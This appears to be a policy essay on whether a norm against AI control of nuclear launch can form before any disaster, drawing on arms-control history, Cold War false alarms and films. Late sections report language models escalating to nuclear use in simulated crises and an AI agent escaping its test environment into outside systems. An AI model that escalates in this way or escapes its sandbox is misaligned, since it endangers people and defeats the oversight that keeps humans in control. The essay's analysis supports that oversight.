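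States without nuclear weapons could make their demands harder to avoid by asking for less at a time. A resolution could repeat the Lima sentence word for word, with the usual reference to disarmament in the preamble, and put the demand for details in a separate paragraph. The United States and China would then have to vote on their own words. They might still vote against them on the grounds that the Assembly should not discuss the matter, and that would hurt the norm more than the 2025 vote did. But they would have to explain why, and they could no longer blame Mexico's drafting.

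## Whether a weapons norm needs a disaster first

Mexico's resolution asked governments to condemn something that has never happened. Sceptics can argue that a norm of this kind will never be strong:

1. Strong norms against weapons grow only out of moral shock.
2. Moral shock needs vivid harm with a known cause.
3. AI control of nuclear launches has caused no such harm.
4. Declarations against it will therefore stay weak.

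The claim about AI is true, although false alarms, films and simulations may partly substitute for a disaster. The first two premises are historical claims with some support. According to Garcia and Herz's *Preventive Action in World Politics* (2016), there are only a few instances of states creating new norms before a problem becomes disastrous. But the first premise is that norms become strong only after a shock, so it is false if even a few early norms became strong without one. In that case, what those norms had in common matters more than how rare they are.

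### The life cycle of a norm

The best-known theory of how norms spread comes from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In the first stage, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about how states should behave, try to persuade governments. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point, though many norms never do. Other governments then adopt it quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate and think well of themselves. In the last stage, states take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

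The stages of a norm's development do not include a disaster, though some norms did begin with one. After seeing the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant helped found the Red Cross. Women's suffrage had no comparable event. Campaigners took from 1848 to 1930 to persuade twenty states, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. An international norm can therefore spread without a catastrophe, but suffrage did not require any state to give up a weapon.

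The sceptics' second premise resembles a claim by Margaret Keck and Sikkink, which Finnemore and Sikkink report. Keck and Sikkink argue that norms spread especially well when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. A ban on landmines fits both conditions well, since a child steps on a mine and loses a leg. Campaigners used graphic pictures of such injuries, and the number of governments supporting a ban rose from about 60 in May 1997 to more than 120 that December.

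An AI-caused nuclear launch would have a much longer causal chain, perhaps from training data to a model, a warning, an officer, a president and a missile. After a nuclear exchange, investigators might never find out what the software had contributed, so even a disaster might not supply the known cause that the sceptics consider necessary. However, Keck and Sikkink say only that norms against harms with short causal chains are particularly effective, not that other norms must fail.

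Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted them. About 60% of the UN's members voted for resolution 80/23, so the norm of human control looks surprisingly advanced by this measure. But states without nuclear weapons gave up nothing by voting for it. The theory gives more weight to "critical" states, without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose. For nuclear launch, those are the nine nuclear-armed states, seven of which accept the principle.

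If the norm is still weak after that much agreement, the lack of a disaster may not be the main reason. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, most norms also need rules that define what counts as a violation and how other states will coordinate their disapproval. The norm against machine launch has neither kind of rule, and governments could write both without waiting for a disaster.

### A ban on gas before the gas

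The history of poison gas counts against the sceptics because the ban came before the disaster. In 1899 Russia, which feared the effects of industrialisation on armaments, convened a peace conference in The Hague. According to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, delegates failed to limit armaments in general, but they banned poison in land warfare and, in a separate declaration, projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas.

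No army had a working gas shell, so there were no victims and no way to know how useful the weapon would be. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, refused to support the declaration partly for that reason. He also thought it illogical to worry about suffocating soldiers with gas when navies could drown sailors with torpedoes.

Most of the other delegates relied on an old prejudice against poison. The historian Christopher Capozzola told MIT News (2013) that the taboo dates from ancient times, when people considered poison treacherous and dishonourable. History News Network likewise attributes the ban to "preformed, negative opinions about chemical warfare". People can evidently be revolted by a weapon before it has hurt anyone, if it resembles something they already despise.

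But the ban did not hold. The declaration applied only in wars between states that had joined it, and it lapsed if a state that had not joined entered the war (NDU Press, 2020). Germany did not need either exception when its troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, because it could argue that the declaration mentioned only projectiles. Its enemies soon used gas too, and by 1918 gas had killed roughly 90,000 people.

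The declaration had no disaster behind it and collapsed in its first serious test, which seems to support the sceptics. It is harder for them to explain why people then tried to ban gas but not artillery, which had killed far more soldiers. The political scientist Richard Price tried to explain this difference in his 1995 article *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*. As Finnemore and Sikkink summarise his view, chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, so their intrinsic cruelty cannot explain why they alone were prohibited in this way.

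The failed declaration seems to be part of the explanation. During the war, people objected to most weapons only when armies used them in certain ways, such as against civilians or the wounded. But any use of gas was controversial, even against soldiers, and the American Legion's *The World's Red Line* attributes this largely to the fact that international law had already forbidden gas shells. The declaration did not keep gas off the battlefield, but it gave people a reason to treat its use as a scandal.

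Governments then repeated and widened the prohibition. *Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists prohibitions from the Treaty of Versailles through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, but the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use it against each other. Bunk, a history website, attributes the later taboo to moral argument, repeated agreements, good timing and, perhaps most of all, the habit of not using gas.

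Sceptics can fairly answer that governments might never have negotiated the Geneva Protocol without the gas casualties of the First World War. The case therefore supports a weaker version of their first premise, that a disaster can greatly strengthen an existing norm, but it does not show that a norm has to begin with one.

### A nuclear disaster before the taboo

The shock of Hiroshima came slowly, which weakens what ought to be the sceptics' best example. Tannenwald (2005) reports in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that about 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. Most American leaders considered them a continuation of the bombing that had already burned Tokyo, and for several years the public was not especially troubled by the new weapon.

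Several groups built the taboo later, for different reasons. In 1948 a UN commission grouped nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction". The Soviet Union promoted bans on using nuclear weapons because the United States had more of them, and a petition from a communist-led peace council quickly gathered 500 million signatures. The largest protests followed the hydrogen bomb tests of the mid-1950s, when people learned that fallout was spreading around the world. Scientists had found radioactive strontium in milk products by July 1953.

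Some American officials had worried early on that their plans would be in danger if people compared radiation to poison gas, and the War Department tried to play down the evidence of radiation sickness in Japan. In October 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that "we must manage to remove the taboo". The Eisenhower administration spent years trying to persuade the public that small nuclear weapons were ordinary ones. By the end of the decade it had failed, though it had thousands of such weapons and wanted the freedom to use them.

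This history shows that a disaster is not enough to produce a norm. It took campaigners, diplomats and rival governments about ten years to give Hiroshima its meaning. But the sceptics claim only that a disaster is necessary, and the taboo did follow the destruction of two cities. Fallout also fits their second premise well, since its source was obvious and it reached children's milk. Tannenwald therefore weakens the idea that shock works by itself but does not disprove that it helps a great deal.

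### Other bans that came early

The gas declaration was one of several bans that states adopted before using the weapon in war, or before using it much.

| Ban | Evidence of harm | How useful the weapon seemed | Did the ban hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | None in battle, but an old aversion to poison | Unknown | No |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Almost none | Low, because balloons were hard to steer | No |
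| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | A nuclear test in space had damaged satellites | Low compared with ordinary missiles | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | None | Low compared with submarines | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Very little in battle, but a familiar injury | Disputed | Yes, so far |

The Hague delegates of 1899 also banned dropping bombs from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Austria had sent unmanned balloons with bombs over Venice in 1849, with little effect, and airplanes did not yet exist. The ban lasted only five years because an American delegate, William Crozier, argued that a more accurate flying machine might one day make wars shorter. By 1907, when the ban came up for renewal, aviation looked promising, and Germany, France and Russia declined to renew it. In 1911, an Italian pilot dropped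 bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Nobody had done so, but in 1962 the United States had exploded a nuclear device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, which damaged several satellites and put out streetlights in Hawaii. A bomb in orbit would have been a poor weapon anyway, because it would pass over its target only at certain times and be harder to maintain and control than a missile in a silo. The Soviet Union developed a missile designed to carry its warhead partway around the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit, and American officials decided that this did not violate the treaty.

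In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied this but vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The denial is some evidence of a norm, because a government that felt free to orbit nuclear weapons would have had no need to deny it. The veto suggests Russia may not be strongly committed to the norm.

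The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. No disaster prompted it. The ban was easy to accept because the treaty does not restrict submarines, which can carry the same missiles, move them and hide them. No state is known to have broken the treaty, but the norm deserves little credit for that, since states gave up little by complying.

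Blinding lasers are the most useful comparison. Since the 1960s the armed forces of about thirty countries had taken an interest in military lasers, which can measure distances, guide bombs, destroy a tank's sensors and blind its crew. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, when there was little experience of such weapons in battle. Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings of experts on how lasers would affect soldiers' eyes and minds, and what it would cost to care for the injured.

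The campaigners against blinding lasers had hardly any victims to show, but everyone could imagine going blind. This helped build support for a ban, as photographs of victims did for landmines. The United States first opposed a ban and then became one of its main supporters, and in October 1995 governments added the ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic (2015) proposed the process as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that the ban has worked "remarkably well to date".

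So the sceptics' first premise is false if "strong" means that states have kept to the rule for decades. Their second premise is also flawed. People need to be able to picture the harm, but the laser case shows that they can do so if they know the same harm from another cause.

### Were these weapons anyone wanted?

Sceptics can argue more convincingly that early bans last only when armed forces don't much want the weapon. Orbital and seabed weapons were less useful than what the superpowers already had. Aircraft turned out to be extremely useful, and the ban on bombing from them did not last.

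Scharre and Lamberth broadly support this view. They argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", and that military value matters most. They cite two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who compared historical attempts at arms control and agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important influence on whether a restriction succeeds. But Scharre and Lamberth think it is too simple to say that states can never ban a useful weapon.

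Gas complicates the argument, because few generals wanted gas shells in 1899 and the declaration against them still failed. Generals wanted gas in 1915, when they were stuck in trenches and chemists could supply it in bulk. A ban's prospects therefore depend more on whether states come to want the weapon later than on whether they want it when they sign.

One reply is that states did want blinding lasers. The political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that many countries had invested in them and that they had "considerable military utility". A Chinese state company was marketing a portable model in the year of the ban. This is a fair point, but the ban was quite narrow. It covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, as the United States and Britain wanted, and still allows lasers that find targets, destroy sensors or dazzle people temporarily. Armies gave up one cruel use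 of the technology and kept most of the others. A narrow rule against machine launch would likewise let them keep most other military uses of AI.

The nuclear taboo is a better example of restraint with a weapon that leaders wanted. Eisenhower's officials thought small nuclear weapons would be cheap and effective, and Tannenwald argues that public revulsion helped to stop them. But that norm developed after the bombing of Hiroshima. None of these cases clearly combines a weapon that armed forces strongly wanted, no earlier disaster, and a norm that restrained them anyway. The sceptics are right that this combination has no good precedent, but a handful of cases cannot show that it is impossible.

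Supporters of early bans can also reply that a ban affects what armed forces want. Once a weapon is in service, officers build plans around it, companies earn money from it and rivals copy it. Watts found that weapons already part of military operations tend to be hard to regulate. An early norm may prevent those interests from forming. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can count the weapons that states would have built without a ban.

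The objection damages the norm against machine launch less than it first appears to. Seven nuclear-armed states say they want people to make the launch decision. If early bans last when nobody wants the weapon, this one should last for now. But a government may come to believe it needs automatic retaliation to deter an attack, as some strategists already argue. The declarations of the last few years would then face a test like that of 1915.

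The norm has some advantages that the gas declaration lacked. Scharre and Lamberth find that restrictions work better when the line is simple, when states are able to comply, and when few states have to cooperate. "No gas" was simpler than a list of permitted uses would have been, and a rule that a person must order every nuclear launch at the time of launch is about as simple. Only nine states can break it, and most of them say they already comply, although checking whether they do is much harder.

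A norm against AI control of nuclear launch decisions has one important disadvantage compared with the norm against gas. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies hold back in the heat of war because they fear the enemy will respond in kind, not because of international disapproval. An army that used gas could expect gas in return. A state that secretly automates its retaliation does not immediately hurt anyone, so its rivals have nothing to respond to. They could only copy it, which would make everyone less safe.

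The failures also show how much wording matters. Germany released gas from cylinders because the declaration mentioned projectiles, and the Soviet Union built a weapon that stopped short of a full orbit. A promise that names only "AI" or "super intelligence" could be evaded in the same way.

Governments could strengthen the norm against poison gas after 1918 because they had survived its failure. A norm against AI control of nuclear launch decisions might not recover in the same way, because a nuclear war started by a machine could leave nobody in a position to negotiate a new treaty.

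### Borrowing force from Hiroshima

Campaigners often try to strengthen a new norm by attaching it to one that people already accept, which scholars call grafting. The aversion to poison helped the ban on gas, and opponents of cluster munitions called them "de facto landmines". Finnemore and Sikkink describe how campaigners made little progress against "female circumcision", because many people approve of circumcising boys. They did much better when they connected the practice to a different norm by calling it mutilation and presenting it as violence against women. Such connections are rarely obvious beforehand, and campaigners have to make them.

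Hiroshima is the natural source for a norm about nuclear launch. Campaigners against blinding lasers did not need many laser victims because people already feared blindness. Likewise, people already know what a nuclear weapon does to a city, even though no city has been destroyed on a computer's orders. This is the best answer to the claim that the norm has no vivid harm behind it.

However, human control worked as intended at Hiroshima. An American president approved the attack, officers planned it and a crew carried it out. The photographs are a powerful argument against nuclear weapons, but not an argument for having a person decide whether to use them. Someone who draws a lesson from Hiroshima will probably want to abolish the weapons, as many supporters of Mexico's resolution do, and the nuclear-armed states will be reluctant to accept that argument.

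The taboo also does not cover retaliation. Tannenwald defines it as a prohibition on the *first* use of nuclear weapons. A machine that launched because of a false alarm would break it, since nobody else would have used a nuclear weapon yet, but a machine that retaliated after a real nuclear attack would not. Hiroshima can therefore give some support to a rule against trusting computers with warnings, but much less to a rule against automatic retaliation, which states have more reason to build.

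It is also unclear how much existing stigma against nuclear weapons a norm against AI launch control could draw on. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judge their use largely by its military effectiveness. People who think this way might accept a machine making launch decisions if it made fewer mistakes than a president. The finding does not refute Tannenwald, whose evidence is mostly about leaders, diplomacy and institutions over several decades. But it is a reason not to assume that mentioning Hiroshima will settle the argument.

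The norm against unauthorised launch is less emotional but may be more useful. Every nuclear-armed state has strong reasons to forbid unauthorised launches by its own forces. American launch codes and keys serve this purpose, and China and Russia both stress control from the top. Campaigners could present a machine starting a nuclear war as an extreme case of unauthorised launch. This would move the public less than Hiroshima does, but it would appeal to the leaders who would have to comply, and they could accept it without feeling ashamed of their weapons.

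Like the nuclear taboo, this graft does not clearly forbid automatic retaliation that a leader has deliberately switched on. Supporters of the norm will have to argue against such systems directly. They could argue, for example, that a leader who orders retaliation in advance cannot know whether the attack will be real or whether retaliation would still serve any purpose.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

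The closest modern comparison is the campaign against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, started it in 2013, and governments have discussed the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The campaign had experienced organisers, support from the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general, and open letters signed by thousands of AI researchers, but it did not have a famous disaster.

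By the autumn of 2026, a binding agreement on autonomous weapons had a great deal of support. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A Peruvian diplomat, Elmer Schialer, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028. Seven countries wanted to finish in 2027. Halfway through the CCW's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC warned governments that they had to act immediately to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

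The result was much weaker. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 members, who decide by consensus, could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They did agree to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

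The campaign had other difficulties besides the lack of a disaster, which sceptics could blame for its slow progress. Autonomy is a function that armed forces can add to almost any weapon, not a type of weapon like a mine. An autonomous drone can look the same as one with a remote pilot, so even its victims may not know which kind attacked them. Above all, many armed forces want autonomous weapons because they can react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams their communications. These difficulties make it hard to tell how much of the slow progress, if any, was due to the lack of a disaster.

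About half the world's states want a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, well above the one-third threshold, but some of the critical states do not. On nuclear launch, most of the critical states have accepted the principle, though they will not let the majority of states write the rule. The nuclear norm is probably better placed, because persuading two more governments and clarifying what seven already say is easier than persuading Russia and the United States to give up weapons they want.

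The autonomous weapons debate also shows the risk of basing a norm on a technology's current flaws. Campaigners have often argued that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this argument implies the weapons would be acceptable once they could make that distinction. They would rather put human dignity first and object to letting a machine decide to kill someone, however accurate it is.

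The warning applies to nuclear launch, where campaigners rely heavily on the risk of error. Dignity is a less convincing replacement for that argument. A nuclear attack on a city kills people without anyone considering them individually, and it is hard to see how their dignity is better protected if a president gives the order. Responsibility is a better reason. A person deciding whether to launch can hesitate, refuse, negotiate or stop, and other people can hold that person to account. A machine does not gain these abilities, or become accountable, by being accurate.

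In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer argues that regulating autonomy in weapons is difficult under the CCW but feasible. The experts' text will not cover nuclear weapons, because the convention deals only with conventional ones, but nuclear diplomats could borrow its definition of human control if the experts manage to write one. Russia would then find it harder to object that the term has no agreed meaning. If the experts settle on a phrase loose enough for every armed force to accept, nuclear-armed states may borrow that instead.

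## Evidence that stands in for a disaster

AI control of launch decisions has not caused a disaster, so supporters of a norm against it cite Cold War false alarms, films, simulated crises in which language models command nuclear forces, and recent failures of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves). Only the false alarms happened inside real nuclear command systems, and the machines involved were nothing like modern AI.

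### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to a summary of declassified papers by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. The warning appeared at NORAD, the Pentagon, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the display looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos rather than a local fault.

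NORAD sent up ten fighters. The president's airborne command post took off too, without the president or the defence secretary. Officers then checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches, and called off the alert.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

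The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to President Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting. He also wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by officials' complacency about them.

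Three more false warnings came within two weeks in 1980. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter, traces all three to one component in NORAD's computers. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. NORAD's computers routinely sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally zero. Some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages reported 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200. SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. A flying command post in the Pacific took off, for reasons that remain unclear. Once again the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual.

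Engineers changed the program to recognise the error if it happened again. When it did, on 6 June, the new program did not identify it immediately. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, reports that some bomber crews had again started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

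The most famous story from these years is also the least certain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoir that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. In a second call, the aide raised the number to 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems had detected nothing.

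Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and historians disagree about the date. The National Security Archive's 2012 account puts the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) puts it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the White House memo places the June alarm in the early morning, and a fault that turned zeros into twos could easily have produced the number 2,200. The story may well be true, but accounts that combine it with the training tape have probably merged two events.

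### Stanislav Petrov's report

The Soviet case is better known but less well documented. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

Petrov later explained that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new warning system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. But he said he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

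Petrov's job was to assess the warning and pass it on, and other people would have had to act before anyone launched a missile. He did not have a launch button, though in the popular version he saves the world by refusing to press it. In 2006 the Russian government said that one warning system alone could never have led to a nuclear strike, though Russia has an interest in saying so. But Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, relations with Washington were terrible, and a warning that Petrov had confirmed would have reached very nervous people. Outsiders cannot settle how close the night came to war, because most of what they know comes from Petrov's interviews and his former commander's memoirs.

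Petrov's story has moved campaigners. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, gave him a posthumous award in 2018.

### Good judgement or bad machines?

Brown thought the American alarms showed the value of people. He warned Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but he trusted "human safeguards" to leave "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy similarly rejects the claim that the alarms nearly led to war. He relies on Hart and Goldwater's *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a Senate investigation of the two June alerts.

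This reply is a problem for both sides. If people caught the errors easily, the alarms are weak evidence of danger but good evidence for keeping people in the process. If the alarms nearly caused a war, they are frightening, but human safeguards look much less reliable. Campaigners often want to claim both that the alarms were dangerous and that human safeguards are reliable, but a stronger case for one weakens the case for the other.

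The American cases do not show any special human insight either. Officers compared the computers' output with the sensors and saw that they disagreed, which a fairly simple program could do. Petrov did something harder when he asked why an enemy would attack with so few missiles, a question his satellite system had no way to consider. But a modern language model could take that question into account and might well reach the same answer. An opponent of the norm can therefore say that all these cases show only how crude the old machines were.

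Developers of an AI warning system could remove the faults seen in 1979 and 1980 and still have little idea what the next one would look like. In 1980, engineers wrote a correction for an error they had seen three days before, and it did not work immediately. Developers would also have to train the system largely on simulated attacks, for lack of real ones, and in 1979 a simulated attack was realistic enough to pass for a real one.

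People also gave the system time, because nobody had to launch while the officers were checking. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms could have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if political tension had been higher. The alarms are therefore evidence for a rule that no warning should lead to a launch by itself and that someone must be free to wait. They are much weaker evidence that people will always judge a warning better than AI.

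In June 1980 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued procedures for confirming computer-generated warnings and told commanders not to raise the readiness of their forces based on such data alone. The military had learned from problems with its own equipment, without a disaster. But the lesson was about procedure, and nobody needed a moral norm to see why it mattered.

### From *Dr. Strangelove* to *A House of Dynamite*

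Films can supply the vivid picture that a false alarm lacks. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, which has built a "doomsday machine" that will retaliate automatically and that nobody can switch off. The machine has deterred no one because the Soviet leader has not yet announced it. The film is a comedy, but analysts still use the machine as shorthand for automatic retaliation. The film's effect on policy is harder to establish. President Kennedy ordered the first electronic locks on American nuclear weapons in 1962, two years before the film came out, though people sometimes credit the film with them.

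*WarGames* (1983) has the best-documented influence. In the film, the military replaces its missile crews with a computer because too many officers refused to turn their keys in a test. A teenager breaks into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game, and the simulated Soviet attack appears on NORAD's screens as real. According to *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwarfare, Ronald Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked his top general whether someone could really break into military computers. A week later, the general reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

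The film showed both a hacker and a machine that replaced missile crews, but the directive addressed only hacking. A film can evidently get a president's attention, but its makers can't control which part of the plot he acts on.

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) had a similar problem. One missile of unknown origin is heading for Chicago, American interceptors fail to stop it, and the president has only minutes to decide how to respond. The film ends before he decides. The documented official reaction was about missile defence. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency wrote an internal memo disputing the film's account of how often interceptors work. The film is also awkward evidence for human control, because humans are responsible for every decision in it and a viewer could easily conclude that nobody should have to make them.

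The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a set of essays on doomsday films in July 2026. In *Introduction*, Drollette (2026) leaves open whether such films have raised public awareness or inspired activism.

Fiction may also make the danger look fanciful. A defence official can truthfully say that nobody plans to build the computer in *WarGames*, and the audience may forget about less dramatic risks, such as a misleading intelligence summary. There is some evidence against this worry, since governments still discuss the subject after sixty years of films about it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that it has reached the United Nations, several US–China summits and the US Congress.

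### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can now watch AI systems make nuclear decisions in games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of invented countries. Most escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are long obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

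Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two invented nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

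In 95% of the games, or 20 out of 21, at least one side crossed the line that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller weapons against military targets. The exception appears to be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Games in which it crossed the tactical line | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
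|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's nuclear action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline, crossing the tactical line in all of them, compared with 17% of its open-ended games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

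The rules of the game explain part of the 95% figure. The side that escalated further gained territory, and territory usually decided the winner. Threats against cities had their full effect only after someone had crossed the tactical nuclear threshold. Sparing civilians didn't count toward winning. In one scenario, players were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A person trying to win might also have used nuclear weapons, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

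The count may also include some threats, because two of the actions above Payne's line only warn of a strategic strike. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence and that newer models might behave differently. Developers have since replaced all three models used in the games.

A later experiment appears to have found the opposite. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios in which the decision-maker was a real nuclear-armed state. The models had to recommend one of five responses, and they answered every version of each question five times. They recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

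The two results are closer than they seem, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of these games would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring, the scenarios and the pressure of repeated play. A real crisis is also a series of decisions, so a low rate per answer is not very reassuring.

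For a government considering an AI adviser, the inconsistency may matter more than the rate. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness, which explains part of this variation. But a leader using such a model would not usually know that asking again might produce a different answer. The models also chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

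Opponents can easily reply to all these studies that no government proposes to let a chatbot make a president's decisions, a point Payne also makes. The simulations are better evidence about AI that assesses crises and drafts options, uses that a rule covering only the launch decision would allow. They also came too late to explain the first promises of human control, in 2022.

### An agent that escaped its test

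In 2026 advocates gained evidence from outside the laboratory. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary published in July, cites a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and gained access to outside computer systems. Its author, Nikita Gryazin, argues that the breach shows why governments should not rely on assurances about how a model will behave and should build several barriers that keep AI tools away from data and functions they are not authorized to use. He says the breach does not demonstrate that a language model could penetrate nuclear command.

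This is a sensible way to use the incident. Gryazin has already conceded that a company's test environment is not a nuclear command system. An opponent can also object that armed forces protect their launch systems far more carefully. That is probably true, but it is another assurance, and the people who set up the failed test presumably believed that it was secure.

The breach is much weaker as a source of moral shock. It had no famous victims, and few people could picture what the agent did. It also involved a system that acted without permission, unlike a launcher that a leader has deliberately switched on.

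The Nobel laureates and other participants who met in Rome that month called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. They also called for governments to carry out "fail-safe reviews" to look for ways that AI could take over or manipulate nuclear forces. Incidents like the breach make such reviews easier to justify. A government could carry one out in secret and without admitting fault, so this is one of the more realistic requests that advocates have made. The treaty is less likely, and there would be much disagreement over what counts as "reckless".

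### Large numbers and public opinion

Estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill could also substitute for experience, but people's feelings do not keep pace with the number who suffer. Slovic and Lin (2026) call this psychic numbing in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*.

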